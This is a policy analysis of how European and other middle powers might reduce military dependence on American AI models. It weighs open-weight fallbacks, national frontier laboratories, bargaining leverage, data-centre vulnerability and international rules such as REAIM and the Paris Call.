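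The chips would still come from an American company. In October 2026 the German government announced a cooperation agreement with Nvidia to bring more of them to Germany. *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026) describes the deal as sensible but no substitute for European control of hardware and software. CNAS found that about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

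The supply of open models is also less secure than it looks. In July 2026, reports emerged that the United States was considering restricting Chinese ones. In one of two public replies that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, the Little Tech Association, writing on 22 July for 179 founders and member companies, asked the government to base its rules on what a model can do and how people use it, rather than on publication itself.

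The association accepted stricter rules for models that a company in a hostile country develops, controls or operates remotely. It did not want those rules to cover public weights that users run at home, unless the foreign company keeps some control or can access the users' data. The distinction is useful to a defence ministry because only the remotely operated models expose its questions to the developer.

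Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Palantir, Mistral and others published a joint statement in favour of open weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed ones creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Both sides had commercial motives. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model, while OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to free ones. The security argument still has some merit, since Hugging Face's defenders used open-weight models against OpenAI's agents that month.

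American restrictions on Chinese models could affect an ally indirectly. Washington could order American cloud companies to stop running the models, or American websites to stop distributing them. It might also refuse to share intelligence with allies that don't remove them. A copy already on an ally's own servers would stay there unless the ally agreed to remove it.

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store model weights they have lawfully obtained and to keep enough computing power to run them. A ministry that waits until a crisis to download a model may find that it is no longer available. They also recommend regular tests in which staff switch from the foreign AI service to the stored model. These tests would show whether prompts and workflows still work after the switch. When the Pentagon replaced Claude, it took months to get them working again.

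### When the data centre becomes a target

Hosting a model at home makes its data centre a military target. During the war that began in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Gupta calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. The sites served customers from countries with different geopolitical alignments, so a customer could lose service because of a war it has no part in.

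A model's weights are easy to protect from a strike. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive, and a ministry can keep copies in several cities. The chips are much harder to replace. If a strike destroyed a country's only suitable cluster, the ministry would still have the weights but couldn't run the model, and it would have to order new chips from the United States during a war.

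A ministry could split its chips between two or three sites and run smaller models on servers in command posts. It could also keep a spare cluster on an ally's territory, farther from the enemy. That would protect against missiles but bring back some legal and political dependence, this time on the ally. A purely domestic system makes more sense for Canada than for South Korea or Poland, which are within easy range of a likely enemy.

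### Germany's plan for three laboratories

Stored models become outdated, so some governments want to share the cost of making new ones. In November 2026 the German government presented a plan to become a "sovereign AI nation" by 2030. One aim is to contribute to at least three European frontier laboratories by then, according to the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, which cites Politico. The government also wants to work more closely with France and Canada on alternatives to the leading models and to support European developers by buying from them, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor* (2026).

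Besides the laboratories, the plan calls for "sovereign" access to the world's best models, with European models as a fallback. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital rights group, says in *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026) that such access will in practice mean Germany keeps relying on American suppliers. It fears that the European projects could merely disguise that reliance, and says the test will be how much money the projects get.

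The sums committed so far are small. SPRIND, a German federal innovation agency, has committed to raise and spend 3 billion euros (about $3.3 billion) on three frontier laboratories, according to its *#117 Mirko Holzer und Johannes Otterbach* (2025). Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a single cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, and cite projections that training one frontier model in late 2027 will cost $1 billion to $3 billion. SPRIND's money might buy one laboratory a cluster, with little left for staff and nothing for the other two laboratories. SPRIND's podcast discusses how Europe could "leapfrog" its rivals. The laboratories cannot outspend those rivals, so they would probably have to find a cheaper way to train models.

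EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reported that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, estimated that "technological sovereignty" would need at least 500 billion euros of investment. She promised a financing proposal, and the leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

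A much smaller EU project, a plan for seven AI "gigafactories" (large data centres for training and running models), has stalled because member states disagree about spending in the 2028–2034 budget (Stanciuc, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, 2026). The preparatory note for the Dublin AI summit also acknowledged that foreign investors often step in when European ones cannot finance large and risky projects (InfoCom, *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI*, 2026). A defence ministry would therefore want to know who owned a "European" laboratory before relying on it in a war.

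### Who would command a shared model?

Suppose Germany, France and Poland jointly own a closed model that runs in a German data centre, and Poland wants to use it to attack Russian military networks. If German officials have to approve each use, they can veto the operation. Poland would then depend on Germany instead of the United States, and would probably have a weaker model.

The partners could instead give each government its own copy of the weights. Poland could then act alone, but Russian spies would have three places to steal the model from instead of one. Germany might also end up having helped pay for an attack it opposed. Publishing the weights would avoid the argument about permission, but Russia could then use the model too.

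Even with private copies of the model, the partners would still have to agree on who gets the shared computers. In a crisis all three armies would want more capacity at once, and the country hosting the data centre could serve itself first. The partners would also have to agree on what to improve in the next model. Poland might want better cyber skills immediately, while Germany might want a model for its factories.

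The most workable arrangement for a shared laboratory seems to be one in which every partner has a private copy of the model and all partners agree in advance on rules for wartime computing. Without these, smaller members would face much the same problem as they do with an American supplier. The German plan offers little guidance on this, since the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie describes the plan's measures as mainly industrial policy.

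Membership is another difficulty, because the countries that would fight together are not the same as those that share an EU budget. The Dublin meeting also put Britain, which has left the EU, on the European team for the Ukraine peace talks, and Germany wants to work on models with Canada. A laboratory with a military purpose might therefore need its own treaty and funding.

### Woodward and Rogoyski's layered strategy

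Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to combine negotiated guarantees, models run on domestic computers, open weights as a hedge, computing power shared with neighbours, investment in skilled people, and better basic cyber security. They reject training a frontier model as unrealistic for a dependent state. They estimate the cost of the parts a state can buy for itself as follows.

| What the state buys | Estimated cost | Problem it addresses |
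|---|---|---|
| Domestic computers to run open or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier cutting off access |
| Legal and practical control of data | Modest | Foreigners seeing sensitive data |
| Open models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Needs the market ignores |
| Testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use a model |

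Even near the top of these ranges, the first year would cost perhaps $400 million, about a tenth of the price of one 100,000-chip cluster. These are order-of-magnitude estimates for government and critical infrastructure. They don't cover an army in the field, whose protected sites and rugged servers for vehicles would cost more.

Britain is already buying most of these layers. It plans to spend £2 billion on expanding public computing twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British companies is training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic. That seems right for office work and routine network defence. Britain also has a technical problem in advanced cyber operations, because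 no model it could run without foreign permission matches the best American ones.

They recommend that organisations using AI have at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different producer states, plus an open-weight fallback. An allied army could hardly send secrets to a Chinese company's servers, so its second source for secret work would have to be a downloaded Chinese model or a European one. They also argue that spending on basic security almost certainly buys more protection today than spending on training models. This advice is the easiest to follow, since a ministry can install updates without anyone's permission.

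### Is reliance on foreign models a trap?

In Berlin in November, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called it a "total trap" for Europe to concentrate on industrial applications while the United States and China build the most advanced models, CursDeGuvernare reported. He argues that applications depend on the underlying models, and that either country could restrict their export. He believes Europe has the talent but lacks the money and computing power, and that no European country can solve this alone.

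Mensch would benefit if Europe followed his advice, but the June order is good evidence for his main point. His case is weaker on what customers will accept. The German search engine Ecosia replaced Mistral's models with Chinese ones and said the switch halved its costs and improved overall performance. Mensch denies that buyers must choose between sovereignty and quality, and points to Large 4's results in cyber security and satellite imagery.

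Leicht, by contrast, argues that middle powers should import the best AI through agreements between governments and developers, because they cannot match the leaders' spending and will fall behind if they use worse tools. He considers a failing national champion especially dangerous because it fails slowly. Ministers who have put hundreds of millions into a laboratory will want to fund it for another year, and may force officials to use its products. An army forced to use them could spend years with a poor model while its enemies used better ones.

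Leicht distinguishes between a supplier raising prices, rationing scarce computing power, and cutting a country off. Competition between suppliers deals with the first, and computers at home or in several other countries help with the second. Against a complete cut-off, he recommends secure national computers for the most sensitive work and a second-tier developer such as Mistral as a joint fallback for European allies. Like Mensch, he wants Mistral to survive, but he would give it only limited support and would not let it displace imports.

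Before the June order, Leicht expected a cut-off to destroy the exporter's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. The order did no such lasting damage. This strengthens the case for a fallback but does little to show that Europe could afford a frontier model.

A state that imports its AI models still needs a lot of computing power to use them widely. Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer estimate that Germany would need the equivalent of 3.4 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2028 to use AI throughout its economy and government. Training its own leading models as well would raise the total to 6 million. In an emergency, some of the computing power Germany needs even without training could run a fallback model for the armed forces.

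Björn Ommer, a computer scientist in Munich, told the Science Media Center that chasing the largest language models does not create sovereignty and that industrial and physical AI is more promising for Europe, according to taz's *Wo Deutschland mit KI punkten könnte*. That focus could help an army that needs better drones or factories, but it would not help an army find software flaws, because a general-purpose model is the main tool for that.

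Mensch is most convincing about such cyber work, where an older or weaker model may fail completely. For most other military work, an army can avoid the trap by importing the best model while keeping its data and software under its own control. It can then switch models when it has to, as the Pentagon did, provided it has another that is good enough.

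## What a middle power gains from a closed model of its own

An army can already download a good open model, train it further on secret documents and run it on its own servers, so a closed national model needs other uses to justify its cost. It might keep the armed forces working after a foreign supplier cuts them off, or help the state bargain for better access to American models. The state could also sell it to countries that want neither Washington nor Beijing as a patron, and having it could give the state more influence over the rules for military AI.

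### Keeping operations going after a cut-off

If Washington ordered every American developer to stop serving France, French staff could switch to a model on their own servers the same day, provided they had practised the switch. That model would not have to be French, since the ministry's chatbot GenIAl already runs on a model with published weights. Owning a model would become useful later, when a national developer could train a successor rather than leave France with a downloaded model that stays as it is.

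Suppose the best Chinese open-weight model is six months behind the frontier and the national model is a year behind, which is roughly where Moonshot's and Mistral's models stood in autumn 2026. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, a stored copy of the last one would remain the better fallback for about six months. After two years it would be two and a half years behind, while the model of a national developer that had kept pace would still be one year behind. So a national model becomes the better fallback only if Washington withholds its closed models, Beijing stops the release of open ones, and both restrictions last longer than six months, whereas the June 2026 order lasted eighteen days.

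The national developer would struggle to keep pace during such a cut-off. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which Brookings says will leave it exposed to American jurisdiction. Installed chips would keep working, and a stock of spares would help. But in a June 2026 interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht points out a second dependence, on AI coding agents. These now do much of the work in leading laboratories, and the best ones are American. European engineers who lost them would be slower just when their country needed a new model.

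Owning a model has a clearer advantage in secret work during a long war. Engineers who trained a model know what went into it, so they have less reason to fear a backdoor and a better chance of adding a missing skill. The International Centre for Defence and Security argues that European allies must be able to use advanced models, without the United States, to coordinate operations in every domain of warfare. A downloaded model would meet much of that need. In advanced cyber operations, a second-tier national model would probably do no better than a downloaded one.

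### Bargaining for better access

A fallback is also useful while access continues, because a state that can manage without American models has less reason to accept harsh terms. Suppose a state values access to a frontier model at 100 and its fallback at *d*. A deal creates a gain of 100 − *d*. If the two sides split this gain equally, the state concedes (100 − *d*)/2, perhaps as money, regulatory changes or support for an American export control.

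A state whose fallback is worth 20 concedes 40, and a national model worth 60 would reduce that to 20. But if the state can download a model worth 50, it concedes 25 without a national model, so the national model saves it only 5.

| Situation | Best open-weight fallback | National model | Concession without national model | Concession with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good open weights available | 50 | 60 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
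| Good open weights unavailable or off limits | 20 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Open-weight model better than the national one | 60 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Advanced cyber operations | 10 | 15 | 45 | 42.5 | 2.5 |

For general work, the third row may be closest to the present, since Mistral Large 4 scores below several Chinese open-weight models. The second row would apply if Beijing stopped the publication of Chinese models, or if a ministry banned them from its classified networks and had only weak Western ones left. But Mistral publishes Large 4, so Poland can have the same fallback as France without paying to develop it. France would gain an advantage over Poland only if the next version were kept closed.

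A government cannot know in advance which row will apply. If it sees a one-in-five chance of moving from the first row to the second, the expected saving is 8 (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20). In a cut-off there is no deal to split, so the national model is worth the full difference between the two fallbacks, which is 10 in the first row and 40 in the second. If Washington bargains harder and takes 80% of the gain from a deal, raising the fallback from 50 to 60 saves 8 instead of 5.

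A state can also improve its terms by having something the Americans need. If it could impose a loss of *L* on them when talks failed, without losing anything itself, its concession would fall to (100 − *d* − *L*)/2, so a point of leverage would reduce the concession as much as a point of fallback. This supports the advice in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026), which rates a position at a chokepoint in the supply chain as valuable in almost every future it examines. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) likewise recommends specialising in one part of that chain. Leicht proposes that governments offer American companies data centres in return for a promise to sell in their countries any model on sale in the United States. The companies would then have a reason to lobby Washington against a cut-off.

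The United States can make threats too. If it could credibly threaten a further loss of 40 through tariffs or reduced intelligence sharing, a state with a fallback of 60 would concede 40, because its fallback would then be worth only 20. Brookings advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to use their supplies of chipmaking equipment and memory as leverage, because that would invite a confrontation. Leicht thinks they might have to threaten to divert those supplies if they wanted to build a frontier model against American wishes. Brookings' advice seems wiser for a country that relies on American troops.

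There is no public case of a middle power getting better access because it had its own model. South Korea had several models when Washington got a South Korean telecommunications company removed from the group using Mythos. The European Union lost its offer of access in June even though it had Mistral. Britain, which has no comparable model, gets to test American ones largely because its AI Security Institute is good at testing.

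Secrecy may also weaken a closed model as a bargaining tool. If an ally's fallback is an open-weight model, American officials can download it and measure how well the ally could manage without American models. If the fallback is a closed national model, the ally has to show them what the model can do or ask them to take its word.

### Supplying states that want neither patron

Some customers care which country's laws apply to their supplier. Brookings expects regulators, security services and insurers to reject Chinese control of critical systems whatever the price, and lists power grids, telecommunications and military maintenance among the likely markets. After June, some of them may be nearly as wary of American control. Canada and Norway had already published the *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026). Canada's government is investing 1.6 billion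 Canadian dollars in Cohere, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*.

However, free models limit how much a seller can charge for a closed one. A buyer who can download a model worth 50 for free will pay at most 10 for one worth 60, plus whatever it thinks a friendlier supplier is worth. That premium could be large for an intelligence agency and close to zero for a supply depot. There are no known sales to foreign armies, so it is unclear how many buyers would pay it.

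The seller would also need orders before it had a finished product. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project. Airbus had a balance sheet, responsibility for delivery, and launch customers with binding orders. Gaia-X produced years of standards work but no competitor to the American companies. Public authorities in the EU spend about 2 trillion euros a year on goods, services and works. If they committed a thousandth of that to European models, the developers would receive 2 billion euros a year, two-thirds of what Mistral raised in September 2026.

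Washington may object to such a market. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. The letter warned that membership was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. The likely target was an AI organisation that China had launched in July with 29 founding members. But Brookings notes that the draft does not mention China, so the wording could also cover a club of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

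A country that buys a closed French model to avoid relying on the United States or China becomes dependent on France instead. Open weights remove most of that dependence, but also most of the seller's leverage and revenue.

### A second centre of decision

France and Britain faced a similar question about nuclear weapons, since their alliance already had American ones. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, British officials argued during the Cold War that their weapons gave NATO a separate centre of decision in Europe. A Soviet leader who expected the United States to stay out of a war would still have had to worry about Britain's weapons. SIPRI is less sure how much this matters today.

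Doubts about the American promise have since revived the argument. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, describes how talk of a peace deal in Ukraine in early 2025 led Europeans to ask whether the United States would defend a NATO member against Russia and, if not, whether British and French weapons could replace American ones. In March 2026 Macron ordered the first increase in French warheads since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* (2026). Daily Sabah's *France to boost nuclear arsenal for first time in decades* (2026) reported that the stockpile was then below 300.

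A European model might create a second centre of decision in cyber operations. Russian commanders planning an attack on Polish networks might expect Washington to withhold its models to avoid escalation. They would be less confident about attacking if Poland could respond with a European model.

The comparison fails because a nuclear force does not have to match its opponent's. If Russian defences stopped 90% of 250 French warheads, 25 would still get through. Macron could therefore say, "If we were to use our arsenal, no state could avoid it," as quoted in To Vima's *Macron Orders Nuclear Warhead Increase, Launches EU Deterrence Plan* (2026). A country with a lagging model has no such assurance. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the British institute's hardest simulated network, and a thousand copies might also have failed.

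A maintained warhead also remains dangerous for decades, but a model that can break into today's networks may be useless against next year's. France can test a missile in full view of Moscow to prove that it works, but if it demonstrated a secret model's best attack, Russian engineers could learn from it and repair the flaw it exploited.

A middle power's own AI model, like Britain's nuclear deterrent, can still depend on foreign suppliers. The UK Defence Journal reports that the British prime minister alone decides whether to use Britain's nuclear weapons. But Admiral West writes in *The UK nuclear deterrent* that Britain relies on American support and goodwill to service, develop and operate them. Similarly, French generals could use a French model without asking Washington, but would still need American chips for its successors.

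Britain and France also have trouble persuading allies to rely on their promises. Under Macron's new policy, French nuclear aircraft may temporarily deploy abroad (Flatoff, *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*, 2026), but France keeps command of the weapons (Chatham House, *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe*, 2026). The Centre for European Reform's *Bridging the Channel* finds that some of the countries most threatened by Russia doubt Britain's guarantee. Similarly, a closed French model would probably reassure France more than it would reassure an ally such as Estonia.

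### Writing and checking rules for military AI

A state with its own model might expect more influence over the rules for military AI, since it has expertise and something to concede in negotiations. The main forum so far is Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, governments discussed the non-binding *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026). It recommends testing systems for defined uses, keeping audit trails and reporting incidents. It also encourages voluntary visits to facilities and arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Audit trails could help settle questions such as what role, if any, AI played in the Minab strike.

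Only 35 of the 85 states at the summit signed the declaration that day, according to Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Dawn, 2026). The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 signatories. Neither the United States nor China is among them, although both endorsed the 2023 document and the United States also endorsed the 2024 one. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate.

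REAIM shows that a middle power can put military AI on the agenda without owning a leading model, since neither the Netherlands nor Spain has one. A powerful capability may make a state less willing to accept rules. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that governments left out a recommendation for a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use. When the UN General Assembly voted in 2025 on a resolution about AI and nuclear weapons, every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, including Britain and France, which endorsed the looser REAIM text.

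Macron also tried to bring in the developers. On 9 November 2026 he gathered about 50 participants in Paris and online, and the meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six states signed, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. Global News also lists Japan as an endorser, but BetaKit does not. China, Google and Meta did not sign, nor did the United States, although its Treasury secretary attended.

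The Paris Call covers advanced models but has no rules specific to armed forces. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported that the signatories promised independent testing, especially for cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and a public collection of non-sensitive results. Developers also agreed to build in ways to shut their systems down. An army that relied on such a system would want to know who could order the shutdown. None of the promises is binding, and Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that they would fail without regulators to follow up on them.

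Mistral's presence may have helped France host the meeting, since Macron could ask a French company to make the same promises as its American rivals. But when OpenAI and Anthropic signed, they probably cared more about France's market and diplomatic standing than about Mistral Large 4.

Middle powers could use their markets more directly, by admitting only AI models that have passed agreed tests and independent audits. LaForge and Orr suggest this for a group including India, Japan, South Korea and EU members, in a commentary described in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They want a common position ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. There is plenty of room for new law. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in twenty middle-power jurisdictions were binding, and that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required a developer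 to have its model evaluated.

One adviser quoted in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* doubted that Canada could achieve much alone, saying that if its prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen." A government that carried out a threat to exclude American models would cut off its own companies and armed forces, so it would need a fallback to make the threat believable. A downloaded model might be enough here too.

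Checking compliance requires skilled testers and access to the model. Britain's institute has both, even though Britain has no national frontier developer. A national model could help a country train testers, and its government could invite foreign inspectors to try their methods on it first. It could not easily invite them to test a model trained on war plans, so an open model, or at least one without secrets in it, would suit this purpose better.

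### Is anything short of the frontier "theatre"?

Leicht (2026) made the case for a much larger project in *The Moonshot*, the weekend after the June order. If frontier models give their owners a decisive military and economic advantage, and no ally can count on American access, a state needs its own frontier model whatever the cost. Anything less is "sovereignty theatre", because it works only if one of those premises is false. Leicht says he is sceptical of the premises and still prefers agreements with the United States, but he thinks the evidence increasingly supports the worst case.

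In the interview he estimates that the project would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay. It would need roughly 3 million recent Nvidia chips, almost 800 times as many as Mistral used to train Large 4. He wants treasuries to treat it like a warplane, which a state buys without expecting to make money from it. The EU, Canada and Australia might join first. Britain, Japan and South Korea would probably prefer their own arrangements with Washington. Washington could also tempt members to leave by offering them data centres and exemptions from export controls.

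Leicht's logic is sound, and both premises look close to true for finding unknown software flaws. His argument is weaker for summaries, supply records and routine network maintenance. He says that a few months' lead in research matters little if a new product takes 24 months to leave the factory, though he expects such leads to matter more as manufacturing speeds up. A minister could not credibly claim that Mistral Large 4 made France independent in offensive cyber operations, but a ministry could reasonably keep it ready for translating documents after a cut-off.

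The $500 billion project would also depend on the United States at first. It would need Nvidia chips and, at least at the start, American coding agents, and Leicht expects Washington to threaten access to both. By his own standard, the coalition would be betting that the Americans would not stop it during the years when it was most vulnerable.

Winter-Levy and colleagues more usefully ask how large the "frontier premium" will be, meaning the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives such as open-weight ones. When progress is fast and the gap is wide, Washington has the means and the motive to restrict access. They imagine American laboratories gaining such a lead partly by blocking distillation and guarding their methods. That would hurt French or Korean developers as well as Chinese ones, so a second-tier model could lose most of its value just when its owner wanted it most. The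 model would keep more of its value if open weights disappeared for political reasons, such as a Chinese export ban, while knowledge of how to build good models kept spreading.

Others hope to reach the frontier more cheaply. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented a plan by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and researchers at several institutes to pool computing, data and talent. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that a group of middle powers share the costs and look for alternatives to today's methods. In "Import Imperatives", Leicht replies that the search for new methods also benefits from scale, and that the leading laboratories have introduced several of them. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, would rather middle powers compete at using frontier models.

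### Would a third producer make the rivalry safer?

If a coalition did reach the frontier, other countries would have more choice and Washington would find it harder to dictate terms. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, expects a wider spread of AI producers to bring new ideas and reduce dependence, but also to create distrust and incompatible national systems. NATO already has to test whether France's Arcadia can work with Maven, and a third set of closed models could add to that testing.

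A new developer of closed models would also give thieves another target. Suppose four developers of closed frontier models each have an independent 5% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is about 19%, and adding a fifth developer with the same risk raises it to about 23%. A laboratory that several governments built in a hurry might well be easier to steal from than the others.

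Secrecy would be harder to manage too. The United States and China must each guess what the other is hiding. A third independent producer would turn that one relationship into three, and an agreement to limit military AI would need a way to check all three governments. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, adding a third team usually, but not always, raises the risk of disaster. American officials might welcome an allied producer, but they might also speed up their own projects if they thought its security was poor.

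These objections apply much less to a second-tier model. Thieves gain little from stealing weights that are no better than those they can download, and leading developers don't have to cut safety tests to stay ahead of one that is a year behind. The coalition most likely to add to the danger is therefore the one that Leicht thinks could provide real independence. It could reduce that danger by agreeing to outside inspection before it has built anything it would want to hide.
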